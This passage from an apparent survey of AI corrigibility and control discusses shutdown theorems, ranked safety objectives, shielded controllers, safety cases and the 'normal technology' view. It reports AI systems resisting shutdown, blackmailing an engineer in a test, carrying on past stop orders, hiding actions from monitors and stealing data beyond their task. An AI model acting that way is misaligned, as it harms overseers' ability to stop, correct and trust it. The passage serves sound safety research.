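The proof for Q-learning assumes that the environment has finitely many situations, each reachable from every other, and that the agent keeps trying every action. Constant interruptions could prevent that exploration, so the button must sometimes fail during learning. The probability that it works has to rise towards 1, for example as $1 - c/\log t$ after $t$ steps, with $c$ at most 1. If $c$ is 1, the button works about 86% of the time after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. A smaller $c$ makes the button more reliable but gives the agent less opportunity to explore.

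Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have given the agent the right reward. They prove that even an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible. But an agent that doesn't learn to avoid interruptions still has no particular reason to repair the interruption button if it breaks.

### Agents that don't care how long they run

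The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which preferences lead an agent to interfere with its button. Thorstad sets out the first of his theorems. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent

- has transitive preferences, so that if it prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, it also prefers $A$ to $C$,
- ranks two options the same way whatever else is available,
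- prefers a higher chance of a better result,
- doesn't care if probability shifts between results it is indifferent between,
- plans by working backwards from its later choices, and
- doesn't mind having interfered with the button in itself.

Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if the button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that expects to do worse will reliably try to cause it. Suppose an agent expects 10 points without a press and 4 with one. If it doesn't interfere, the chance of a press is 50% and it expects 7 points. If it can reduce that chance to 10% by interfering, it expects 9.4.

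Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it finds in the street, but drops it when he asks. A request is also evidence that carrying on could do harm, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes would mind having defied them, which contradicts the last assumption. Thorstad concludes that the theorem doesn't show that agents will resist a clear and urgent request, unless we also assume that they care very little about human preferences. This limits what the theorem predicts, but designers can still use it to identify the preferences they would have to change.

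Thorstad raises a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about situations that training didn't cover. Suppose a reward function fits everything in training and makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation. If we swap the value it gives to being off with the value of a state the agent can keep returning to, the new function fits the training equally well, but a patient enough agent will prefer to stay on. If there are many such states, most of the reward functions that fit the training favour staying on.

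The theorem predicts resistance to shutdown only if training is equally likely to produce any of these functions. Thorstad calls that implausible because networks generalise from similar cases. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. But the theorem does show that training data alone don't determine how an agent will respond to shutdown in a new situation.

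Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Such an agent prefers a good hour to a bad hour, but has no preference between running for an hour and running for a day, so it has no reason to delay shutdown.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this in gridworlds, simple computer games in which an agent moves from square to square and collects coins. A button lets the agent make the game longer. The researchers scored the agents on neutrality, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

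$$-\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l).$$

When a game has two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, and one that picks the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47. A second score, usefulness, compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

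He points out that this definition of usefulness leaves out the coins an agent loses by being neutral. If the short game offers one coin and the long game two, an ordinary agent always chooses the long game and gets two coins, while a neutral agent gets 1.5 on average. If the long game offers 100 coins, the ordinary agent gets 100 and the neutral one averages 50.5, yet both have perfect usefulness scores. A delivery robot trained in this way might have no incentive to recharge its battery, since that also makes its trajectory longer. Cullen and colleagues are aware that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown, which the gridworld results don't measure.

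### Ranking the objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, returns to the five requirements of Soares and colleagues and argues that an ordinary single reward can't guarantee them in every environment. He replaces it with five objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
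5. Do the task.

Each objective has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on the other objectives can justify acting without approval. The first objective scores $+1$ if the agent waits for approval and $-1$ if it doesn't, so disobeying lowers the total score by twice that objective's weight. Suppose waiting for approval has a weight of 73, truthfulness 42, avoiding irreversible effects 41, and the task 1, and that task scores run from $-10$ to 10. By disobeying, the agent could gain at most $84 + 41 + 20 = 145$ on the last three objectives, but it would lose 146 on the first, so its total score would always fall.

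Nayebi proved that, for a single decision, an agent that maximises this total always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and never lies. If designers can only approximate the objectives, the probability of a violation rises at most in proportion to the errors. To prove that the agent also benefits people, he has to assume a vigilant human who switches it off whenever that seems better than letting it act.

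The theorem for longer tasks is much weaker than it appears. It requires the safety margin for the fourth objective to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of the weights, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is how much the agent values a reward one step from now relative to the same reward immediately. That margin is at most the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight because each of the first three weights is larger. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, which means the agent must prefer one point now to nine points at the next step.

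The bound on violations also contains the factor

$$1 + \frac{1}{\gamma} + \dots + \frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}$$

for a task of $T$ steps. With $\gamma$ below 1/9, this exceeds 400 million after only ten steps, so the errors in the learned objectives would have to be minute. For agents that plan ahead, the theorem therefore offers no usable guarantee.

The definitions also leave gaps. Nayebi counts an agent as truthful if every sentence it utters is true, so it could still mislead its owner by leaving things out. The agent also has to ask before every action, which would be tiresome with a mail assistant and unworkable with an agent that takes thousands of actions an hour.

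The theorems describe an agent that maximises the five objectives. Nayebi suggests ways to measure each of them in a language model, but admits that the measures of truthfulness and irreversible effects work for chats of about 4,000 tokens and would need richer data for agents that run for hours. If an attacker alters the agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever break the rules, for the same reason that none can solve the halting problem, but he proves that checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

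### What models do when told to stop

Language models are not designed to maximise a written utility function, so researchers have to test how they respond to shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails saying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is, because the result comes from a single staged scenario.

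Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested this more systematically. They gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. In the 2026 version of the study that Thorstad cites, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

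The wording of the instructions made a large difference to how often the models resisted shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they added that shutdown came first even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

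Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that conflicting instructions explain the resistance. The models were told to finish the problems and also that a shutdown would interrupt them, and it wasn't clear which took priority. When the researchers also told three leading models how to allow the shutdown, by continuing to request problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it.

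The second result is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation, since being replaced should give a model more reason to resist. Thorstad adds that Palisade used a single task, which involved no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that remained after clearer wording came from one model. He takes the results for the other models as evidence against widespread resistance.

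The reinterpretation is less reassuring to someone who needs a stop command to work. An operator in a hurry may not write a careful explanation, and the agent's existing instructions may conflict with the command in ways nobody foresaw. Even if only 2% of stop commands failed, that would be about 20 in every 1,000.

*Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) reports much worse results for agents that face harmful tasks. The researchers tested OpenClaw, an agent program running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, on 900 high-risk tasks that each included a restriction or control signal, such as an order to stop. The table shows how often the agent carried on regardless, with and without two sets of added safeguards.

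| Set-up | All tasks | Exploring internal systems | Keeping unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 63% | 93% | 75% |
| SafeSkills | 58% | 90% | 71% |
| AutoSkills | 59% | 91% | 72% |

The safeguards helped only slightly. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction and then pursued the forbidden result by other steps. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat control signals as preferences in a conversation rather than binding orders.

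These percentages measure more than resistance to shutdown. All the tasks were harmful requests, many of them written to get around a model's training, and the agent also failed if it gave useful advice towards the forbidden aim. Part of the 63% reflects the familiar problem of models not refusing such requests. The researchers tested only one agent program, mainly with one model, so the rates may be quite different for other programs and models.

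### Willing to stop, or possible to stop

All these experiments measure whether a model is willing to stop, not whether an operator can force it to. When o3 resisted shutdown in the Palisade test, it kept answering mathematics problems. The researchers could still have ended the program from outside or unplugged the computer, and the test did not show whether o3 could have prevented that.

Conversely, the mail assistant could stop willingly while its forwarding rule keeps running. A fully corrigible assistant would mention the rule or remove it before stopping, which is why Soares and colleagues' definition requires more than obeying a shutdown button.

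An operator's power to switch off an agent depends on facts such as who controls the computers, which passwords the agent has and whether the agent can reach the switch. It also depends on noticing the problem, which took OpenAI several days in the Hugging Face incident. Engineers can check many of these facts directly, but they can only estimate from a model's behaviour in tests how willing it is to be switched off.

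An agent's willingness to be switched off matters more as it gains ways to prevent it, for example by copying itself to other machines or misleading the people who watch it. Soares and colleagues thought it unwise to build a system that would resist its creators if it could, because a capable enough system might find a way around its restraints. They advised removing the incentive to resist, but nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably in a trained network. A model that ignores 2% of stop commands needs a switch that works without its cooperation.

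## Can a system be built so that its limits hold by construction?

Several proposals try to make every limit on an AI system work without the network's cooperation. Their designers want to build the system around the network, or replace the network altogether, so that forbidden outcomes cannot occur. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined a family of such designs. Each adds three components to the AI:

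- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier uses the world model to check the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification. It issues a proof, or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The filter that Melo and colleagues proposed evaluates each output in isolation. A verifier with a world model can also evaluate what the output will cause.

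### A shield for a water tank

Suppose a neural network runs the pump for a water tank whose level must never exceed 100 centimetres. Each minute the network orders enough water to raise the level by $u$ centimetres, where $u$ is between 0 and 10. The water then takes a minute to come through the pipe. Customers meanwhile lower the level by $w$ centimetres a minute. If $h$ is the level and $p$ is the water already in the pipe, the world model is

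$$h' = h + p - w, \qquad p' = u, \qquad 2 \le w \le 6,$$

where $h'$ and $p'$ are the values a minute later. The specification is that $h$ is always at most 100.

It isn't enough to stop the pump when the tank is full. If the level is 98 and another 10 centimetres are in the pipe, the tank will overflow within a minute, whatever the network orders. The designers therefore need a set of safe states that the system can always stay inside. Here it consists of all states with $h \le 100$ and $h + p \le 102$. From any of these, the next level is at most $h + p - 2$, which is no more than 100. The next state is also in the set if $h + p - 2 + u \le 102$, which gives the rule

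$$u \le 104 - h - p.$$

Since $h + p$ is at most 102, the rule always permits orders of up to 2.

A shield is a small program that replaces any order that could lead out of the safe states. With a level of 90 and 8 centimetres in the pipe, the largest safe order is 6, so if the network orders 10, the shield replaces it with 6. Even if customers use only 2 centimetres in each of the next two minutes, the level rises to 96 and then to exactly 100. The proof of safety is a few lines long and holds whatever the network orders, so nobody has to analyse the network's weights.

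Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already prove that controllers will keep robots and drones in a safe region. They also suggest modelling people the way this model treats the customers. The model allows any pattern of use within the limits, without predicting when anyone will take a bath, and the proof has to hold for every such pattern.

### When the world model is wrong

The proof applies only to the modelled tank. Suppose a valve in the street closes and customers draw no water for two minutes. If the level starts at 90 centimetres, with enough water already in the pipe to add 8 more, it rises to 98 and then to 104, even though the network, the shield and the proof all worked as intended.

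Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a proof that covers $n$ steps supports a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

that the real system meets the specification. With one step per minute and $\epsilon$ at one in 10,000, this is about 87% for a day and practically zero for a year. To reach 99% for a year, $\epsilon$ would have to be below about one in 52 million. These are lower bounds, because the tank won't overflow every time the model is wrong. But nobody can prove the value of $\epsilon$ itself, so engineers have to estimate it from experience.

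The designers can also make the world model more cautious. If it allows for customers drawing no water, the rule becomes $u \le 100 - h - p$, and the shield lets through 2 centimetres instead of 6. The tank then stays within its limit even with the valve closed, but it fills more slowly. A high-probability bound of the kind Perrier favours may waste less capacity, but it requires a good estimate of how often the valve closes.

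Another precaution is to monitor the model's assumptions while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup system that takes over when an assumption fails, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. In the tank example, a meter would reveal the missing demand after one minute, but too much water would already be in the pipe by then, so the backup would need a drain.

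A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of the approach, thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but that a real guarantee would make it pointless. This is a fair objection to anyone who promises certainty, but less fair to a guarantee that depends on a stated world model, because the proof assumes the model is accurate and monitoring checks that assumption.

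### Is proof the only path to control?

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the much stronger claim that provable safety is the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. No system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof may take a very capable AI, but a small and reliable program can check it, so people could use the proof without trusting the AI that found it.

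In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms and turns them into proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Chips and operating systems around the world would run nothing else. They expect that most of the powerful systems people deploy would not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. This avoids verifying a trillion weights, but it requires turning what a language model has learned into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that language models outperform anything people know how to program by hand.

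They illustrate the plan with an example in which terrorists use AI to design and spread a virus. Under the plan, the design software, the computer chips, the drones and the machine that makes the DNA would each not operate without a proof of safety.

If "guaranteed" means mathematically proved, then only proof can guarantee control, almost by definition. It is harder to say whether a proof can cover the events people worry about. Hardware is one difficulty, since Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their chips. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want proofs for the hardware too. Their plan also needs global standards, because a powerful chip outside the scheme would run any program.

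### Does the physical world fit into a proof?

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of both proposals in 2024. His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, whereas the dangers lie in the physical world. For example, NASA engineers preparing the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars used a formal tool to check every state of a computer design used on the lander. The check covered errors in the design, but not defective transistors or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software.

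Dickson then considers a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound for any DNA sequence a customer orders. He argues that this would require predicting what an unknown virus does to a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

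Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This is a good defence of Dalrymple and colleagues, but not of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write that it would be "provably physically impossible" for a system to break its contract. The reply also leaves the virus problem unsolved, since nobody can calculate a reliable probability of harm without knowing a good deal about the biology.

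A narrower specification avoids some of this difficulty. A DNA synthesis machine can reject every sequence on a fixed list without a model of the human body, because it only has to compare symbols. Dalrymple and colleagues count machines that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier early goals. But such a machine could still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

An older objection is that theories of physics may change. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that a proof about a real AGI would survive the next revision of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate. They concede the more practical problem that physics alone isn't enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone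 has to measure.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to model. This seems too optimistic. The AI needs only one plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan it might try. The AI's own predictions might also take a form that people can't read.

People are harder to model than chips or pumps. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything a person might do. The pipes limit how much water a customer can use, but nothing comparable limits how someone may react to an email. If the mail assistant's world model allowed every reaction, the verifier would have to block every message. Strong guarantees therefore seem most realistic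 where harm depends on quantities that engineers can measure and bound.

These programmes had not settled the dispute by 2026. Tegmark and Omohundro could already point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which had taken enormous effort to verify. The best tools in the 2026 verification competition proved narrow properties, mostly of small networks. Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI have said the real tests will be projects funded by ARIA, a British public research agency, and others. No result so far gives a guarantee for anything as general as the mail assistant.

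### A predictor without goals

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a different kind of system called Scientist AI, which would form theories about the world from evidence and answer questions but would not act. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes its two main parts. A world model estimates how probable each theory is given the evidence, and an inference machine uses these theories to give several possible answers to a question, each with a probability. Scientist AI could therefore protect people from an agent by estimating the risk of each action the agent proposes.

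Suppose an agent wants to clean the water tank with a new chemical. A theory with a probability of 90% implies a 0.1% chance of harm, and another with a probability of 10% implies a 30% chance. The overall risk is

$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.0309,$$

or about 3%. If the limit is 1%, the guard blocks the action. A system that relied only on the likelier theory would put the risk at 0.1% and let the agent go ahead.

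Working out these probabilities exactly usually takes far too much computation. In the related method that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a neural network estimates them, and further training should bring the estimates closer to the true values. The guard is then only as reliable as these estimates.

A predictor without goals is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query it for the command most likely to achieve some aim, run that command, add the result to the evidence and repeat. The program as a whole would pursue the aim, even though the predictor still has no goal. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection to goalless systems in general. He expects people to give such systems goals, turn them into agents and remove human oversight wherever it slows them down, because competitors will do the same.

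The design still has some use despite this objection. An agent built this way would get its aim from the person who wrote the loop, which at least removes the danger that training has given the predictor a hidden aim. The same predictor could also veto the agent's harmful commands. But whoever writes the loop can leave out the veto, so the design makes one component safer without limiting what people build from it.

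### Networks that people can read

Worden claims that large networks can never be reliable by themselves because engineers have no workable theory of them. He compares them to a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if the program passes 120 tests, we can't trust it on other numbers, because nothing connects one entry in the table to the next. We trust a pocket calculator because a simple theory explains why it works for every pair of numbers. Worden argues that the only complete theory of a large network is a list of its billions of weights, and that nobody can use such a list to predict anything without running the network.

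This claim is too strong, because networks often answer correctly on inputs that were not in their training data, so they must have learned some regularities. The study of tiny transformers that find the largest number in a list shows that people can sometimes identify these regularities and use them in a proof. Verifiers also routinely prove general properties of small networks across a set of inputs, although Worden writes that there is no deductive way to do this. Even for the multiplication table, a random sample of tests supports a claim about the error rate. His argument is strongest about worst-case guarantees for the largest models, where no usable theory exists yet.

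Worden proposes enclosing the network in a guardrail that can veto its outputs and whose theory is simple enough to allow proofs. His example is a steam locomotive, whose designers needn't consider fields and beaches because it almost never leaves the rails. The shield confines the tank in the same way. But Worden also thinks the guardrail needs a world model that includes people's minds and societies, and that this model must be conventional software instead of a neural network. Writing such a program would be extremely ambitious.

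Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest that researchers might extract a readable policy from the network, meaning the rules it uses to choose actions, and prove directly that the policy is safe. They suspect that this is often harder than writing a world model. In chess, for example, the rules of the game are much simpler than a good strategy for playing it.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried training networks to be readable from the start. In their weight-sparse transformers, most weights have to be zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. For several simple tasks, the researchers could isolate small circuits that people can follow. Making the weights sparser made the models worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off between readability and ability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi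 K2 has more than ten thousand times as many weights. A readable circuit is also not yet a proof that a limit holds, although it could make one easier to find.

### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using it for the most capable AI models, whose developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case can include proofs, but it can also rely on tests and expert judgement.

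The argument often depends on how several safeguards work together. Suppose a harmful action has to get past a filter, a monitor and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs), and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the action succeeds once in a million attempts. But if the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw that disables all three, the risk is at least a thousand times higher than it would be with independent failures. Reviewers therefore have to check whether the failures are independent as carefully as they check the three failure rates.

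OpenAI took up safety cases after pausing training of its most capable models in September 2026, when one of them gained limited access to the internet. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, on 29 September the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models become more capable. Its guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards success at tasks. They recommended keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards, and using monitoring that can pause a training run automatically.

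In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz wasn't sure this would be enough, but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training on 1 October, two days after publishing the guidelines. During the pause, it blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found.

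According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It now uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others may still prevent or limit the harm. This approach aims for less than a guarantee, and it still depends on evidence about each layer.

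An outside review showed how weak that evidence can be. The Straits Times reports that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. A safety case that relied on the monitor before the review would have contained a false premise, even if the rest of its argument was sound.

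## Is AI a tool whose risk depends on how wisely people use it?

The quality of a safety case depends on how well people write it, check it and fix its faults. People who see AI as a tool consider this normal, because aircraft and power stations also depend on careful people. They think AI's risk likewise lies mainly in how companies, governments and users handle it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University gave the best-known statement of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their sense of the word, a "normal" technology can still be important. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI to electricity. He expects its effects to take decades, because many other things have to change before AI becomes useful across the economy.

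### Keeping power away from the system

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but they would rather stop systems from gaining power than try to make sure systems use it well. Researchers who fear superintelligence take the second approach because they tend to assume that a capable enough system will gain power whatever people do.

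Controls on the mail assistant, like the shield on the water tank, can work without anyone understanding the network's weights. The assistant's owner can deny it access to the folder of bank statements, following the security principle of least privilege. A circuit breaker can cut it off if it sends more than 30 messages in an hour. Delaying each message by ten minutes gives the owner time to cancel a mistake, and a monthly audit can reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time.

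Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such methods with two extremes. One is to rely on alignment alone, which leaves every safety decision to the model. The other is to require a person to approve every action. Then either the person approves actions without properly checking them, or the developer loses business to a less safe competitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt controls largely out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. They expect regulation to fill the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly had a strong safety culture, pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. A few companies in one industry are weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe social media as a case where market forces arguably failed, partly because it is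 hard to trace a harm to a particular product.

The argument also assumes that AI will not become much more capable than people who work with AI. If a future system could persuade its operators to lift a limit, or find a way around it that they and their own AI tools had missed, these controls would offer much less protection. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, but they say they cannot be certain of their predictions.

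### Requests that look the same

Their argument about misuse starts from the information available to a model. A criminal who uses AI for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or money, may ask it to collect public information about a company's staff and then write a persuasive email. Marketing departments ask for the same things. Only the criminal's plan makes the steps harmful, and the model isn't given that plan.

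Suppose 1,000 people use the same words to ask a model to write a friendly reminder about an unpaid invoice, and one of them is a fraudster. If the model has only the request to go on, it can either help the fraudster or refuse 999 honest people, and more training won't change that. Developers could give the model more context, such as the user's private messages, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this would break the principle of least privilege and create new opportunities for data theft.

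They conclude that the main defences belong at the downstream points an attack has to pass through. Defences against phishing include mail filters, browser warnings and staff training. Suppliers can help defend against biological weapons by screening orders for dangerous materials.

This argument is convincing for requests that honest people often make. It is less convincing for requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make, because refusing them would turn away few honest people. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that training has made models' outputs less harmful and can hinder casual attackers.

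In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to governments that want to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Suppose restrictions delay attackers by four months. A bank that can repair its software in one month benefits, but a hospital that needs a year doesn't, unless someone helps it move faster. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in that kind of help, which they call resilience.

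Their precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. It has long worked on a scale no person can match, and anyone could download it, yet it became a core tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do. But they don't claim that such transitions are painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and today many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Narayanan expects the wider economy to adopt AI slowly, but that gives no protection here, because attackers can use it without first reorganising a company.

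### A risk that research might rule out

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if it may turn out to be zero and research could show this. For example, astronomers estimated in early 2025 that an asteroid had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements showed which. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends mostly on future events that nobody can measure now.

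A speculative risk can still deserve attention, as the asteroid did. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this one because of how organisations adopt technology. They imagine a robot, told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, that ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its operators, they argue, would immediately shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted such a system with important decisions. They consider deception, where a system behaves well only until it has enough power, an important engineering problem that developers can address with testing and better detection. Detecting deception is harder if models can recognise tests, as o3 sometimes did.

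The argument applies to systems that organisations introduce step by step. It doesn't cover harm a system does while its developers are still testing it, as happened in several of the 2026 incidents.

### Why a tool need not be neutral

People often confuse the tool view with a simpler claim about misuse. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) says he worries less about AI killing humanity than about people using it to oppress, hurt and kill each other. Others go further and say that a tool is neutral, so whether it does good or harm depends entirely on the user.

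The risk doesn't depend only on how wisely people use an AI, because its designer settles part of the risk before any owner makes a choice. For example, one version of the mail assistant might send every message immediately, while another waits ten minutes before sending. If equally careful owners make the same number of mistakes with each, the first version will do more damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the companies that develop and deploy AI the primary responsibility for preventing accidents, and they don't claim that AI is neutral. They expect it to amplify existing problems such as inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, which they consider far more important than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly gives little credence to claims that AI is about to act on motives of its own, but warns that software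 can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

The "people" in "how wisely people use it" can mean users alone, or everyone who builds, sells, regulates and uses AI. In the wider sense, the claim is easier to defend but less informative, because almost any technology is safe if wise people can decide not to build it.

### Means that the user did not choose

Stuart Russell's objection applies even if every user means well. An agent given a goal chooses its own steps, which the user may never have considered, let alone approved. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he compared this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Like the UN panel, Russell attributes the danger to misalignment combined with competence.

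In November 2026, he explained the Hugging Face breach the same way. According to the Hindustan Times, he said that OpenAI had asked its agents to do well in a cybersecurity exam, and that they decided to steal information from another company to do so, which nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do.

An agent can also do harm while trying to carry out a sensible request. The Indian Express' *AI’s real danger is not the future* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was clearing temporary files for a project in Bengaluru that records historical inscriptions. One of its commands contained an error and started deleting the project's records. The agent took four minutes to recognise this, and its own safety system then twice blocked its attempts to stop the deletion. About 15% of the records were lost. The organisation responded by spending 1.5 million rupees on better backups,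 the kind of downstream defence that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

Russell went further in autumn 2026. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, whose title summarises his view, quotes him as saying "I think it's about time" in October, after OpenAI scrapped a model that tests had shown was deceptive. OpenAI had planned to release the model as GPT-6.1 Astra.

In November he gave a reason to expect such trouble (Hindustan Times, *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*). Until about 2020, he said, researchers tried to build systems that choose actions likely to succeed, but since then they have trained systems to imitate what people write. People want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, so a system that imitates their writing will probably end up with the same objectives. It might then take control of the internet to stop anyone from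 switching it off, and people would have to choose between accepting its control and causing an economic collapse.

To predict what a greedy character will write, a network needs some representation of greed, but that doesn't mean greed will direct the network's own actions. Its training text also contains much obedience and self-sacrifice, and post-training changes the mixture again. Russell said "we know for a fact" that these systems have a very strong instinct for self-preservation, and cited tests in which models blackmailed an engineer. The shutdown experiments don't support such certainty, since resistance often disappeared when researchers made the instructions clearer. But his main point about means and ends doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

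Russell, too, accepts that misuse is a danger. In Hindustan Times' *Imitation learning could give AI self-preservation instinct*, he says that AI systems also go along with human misbehaviour, such as a request to carry out a cyberattack. He proposes "a barrier across the racetrack" that would stop any company from going further until it has shown that doing so is safe.

The likelihood of the worst outcomes remains a matter of opinion. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%. In February Russell said that some engineers thought the probability of catastrophe was 60 or 70%, and compared this with a limit of one in 10 million per year for European nuclear plants. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". If he meant a factor of more than 10 million, this can't be right, because even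 a 100% probability is only 10 million times that limit. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists a 2024 essay in which they argue that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy.

### Wise users and obedient systems

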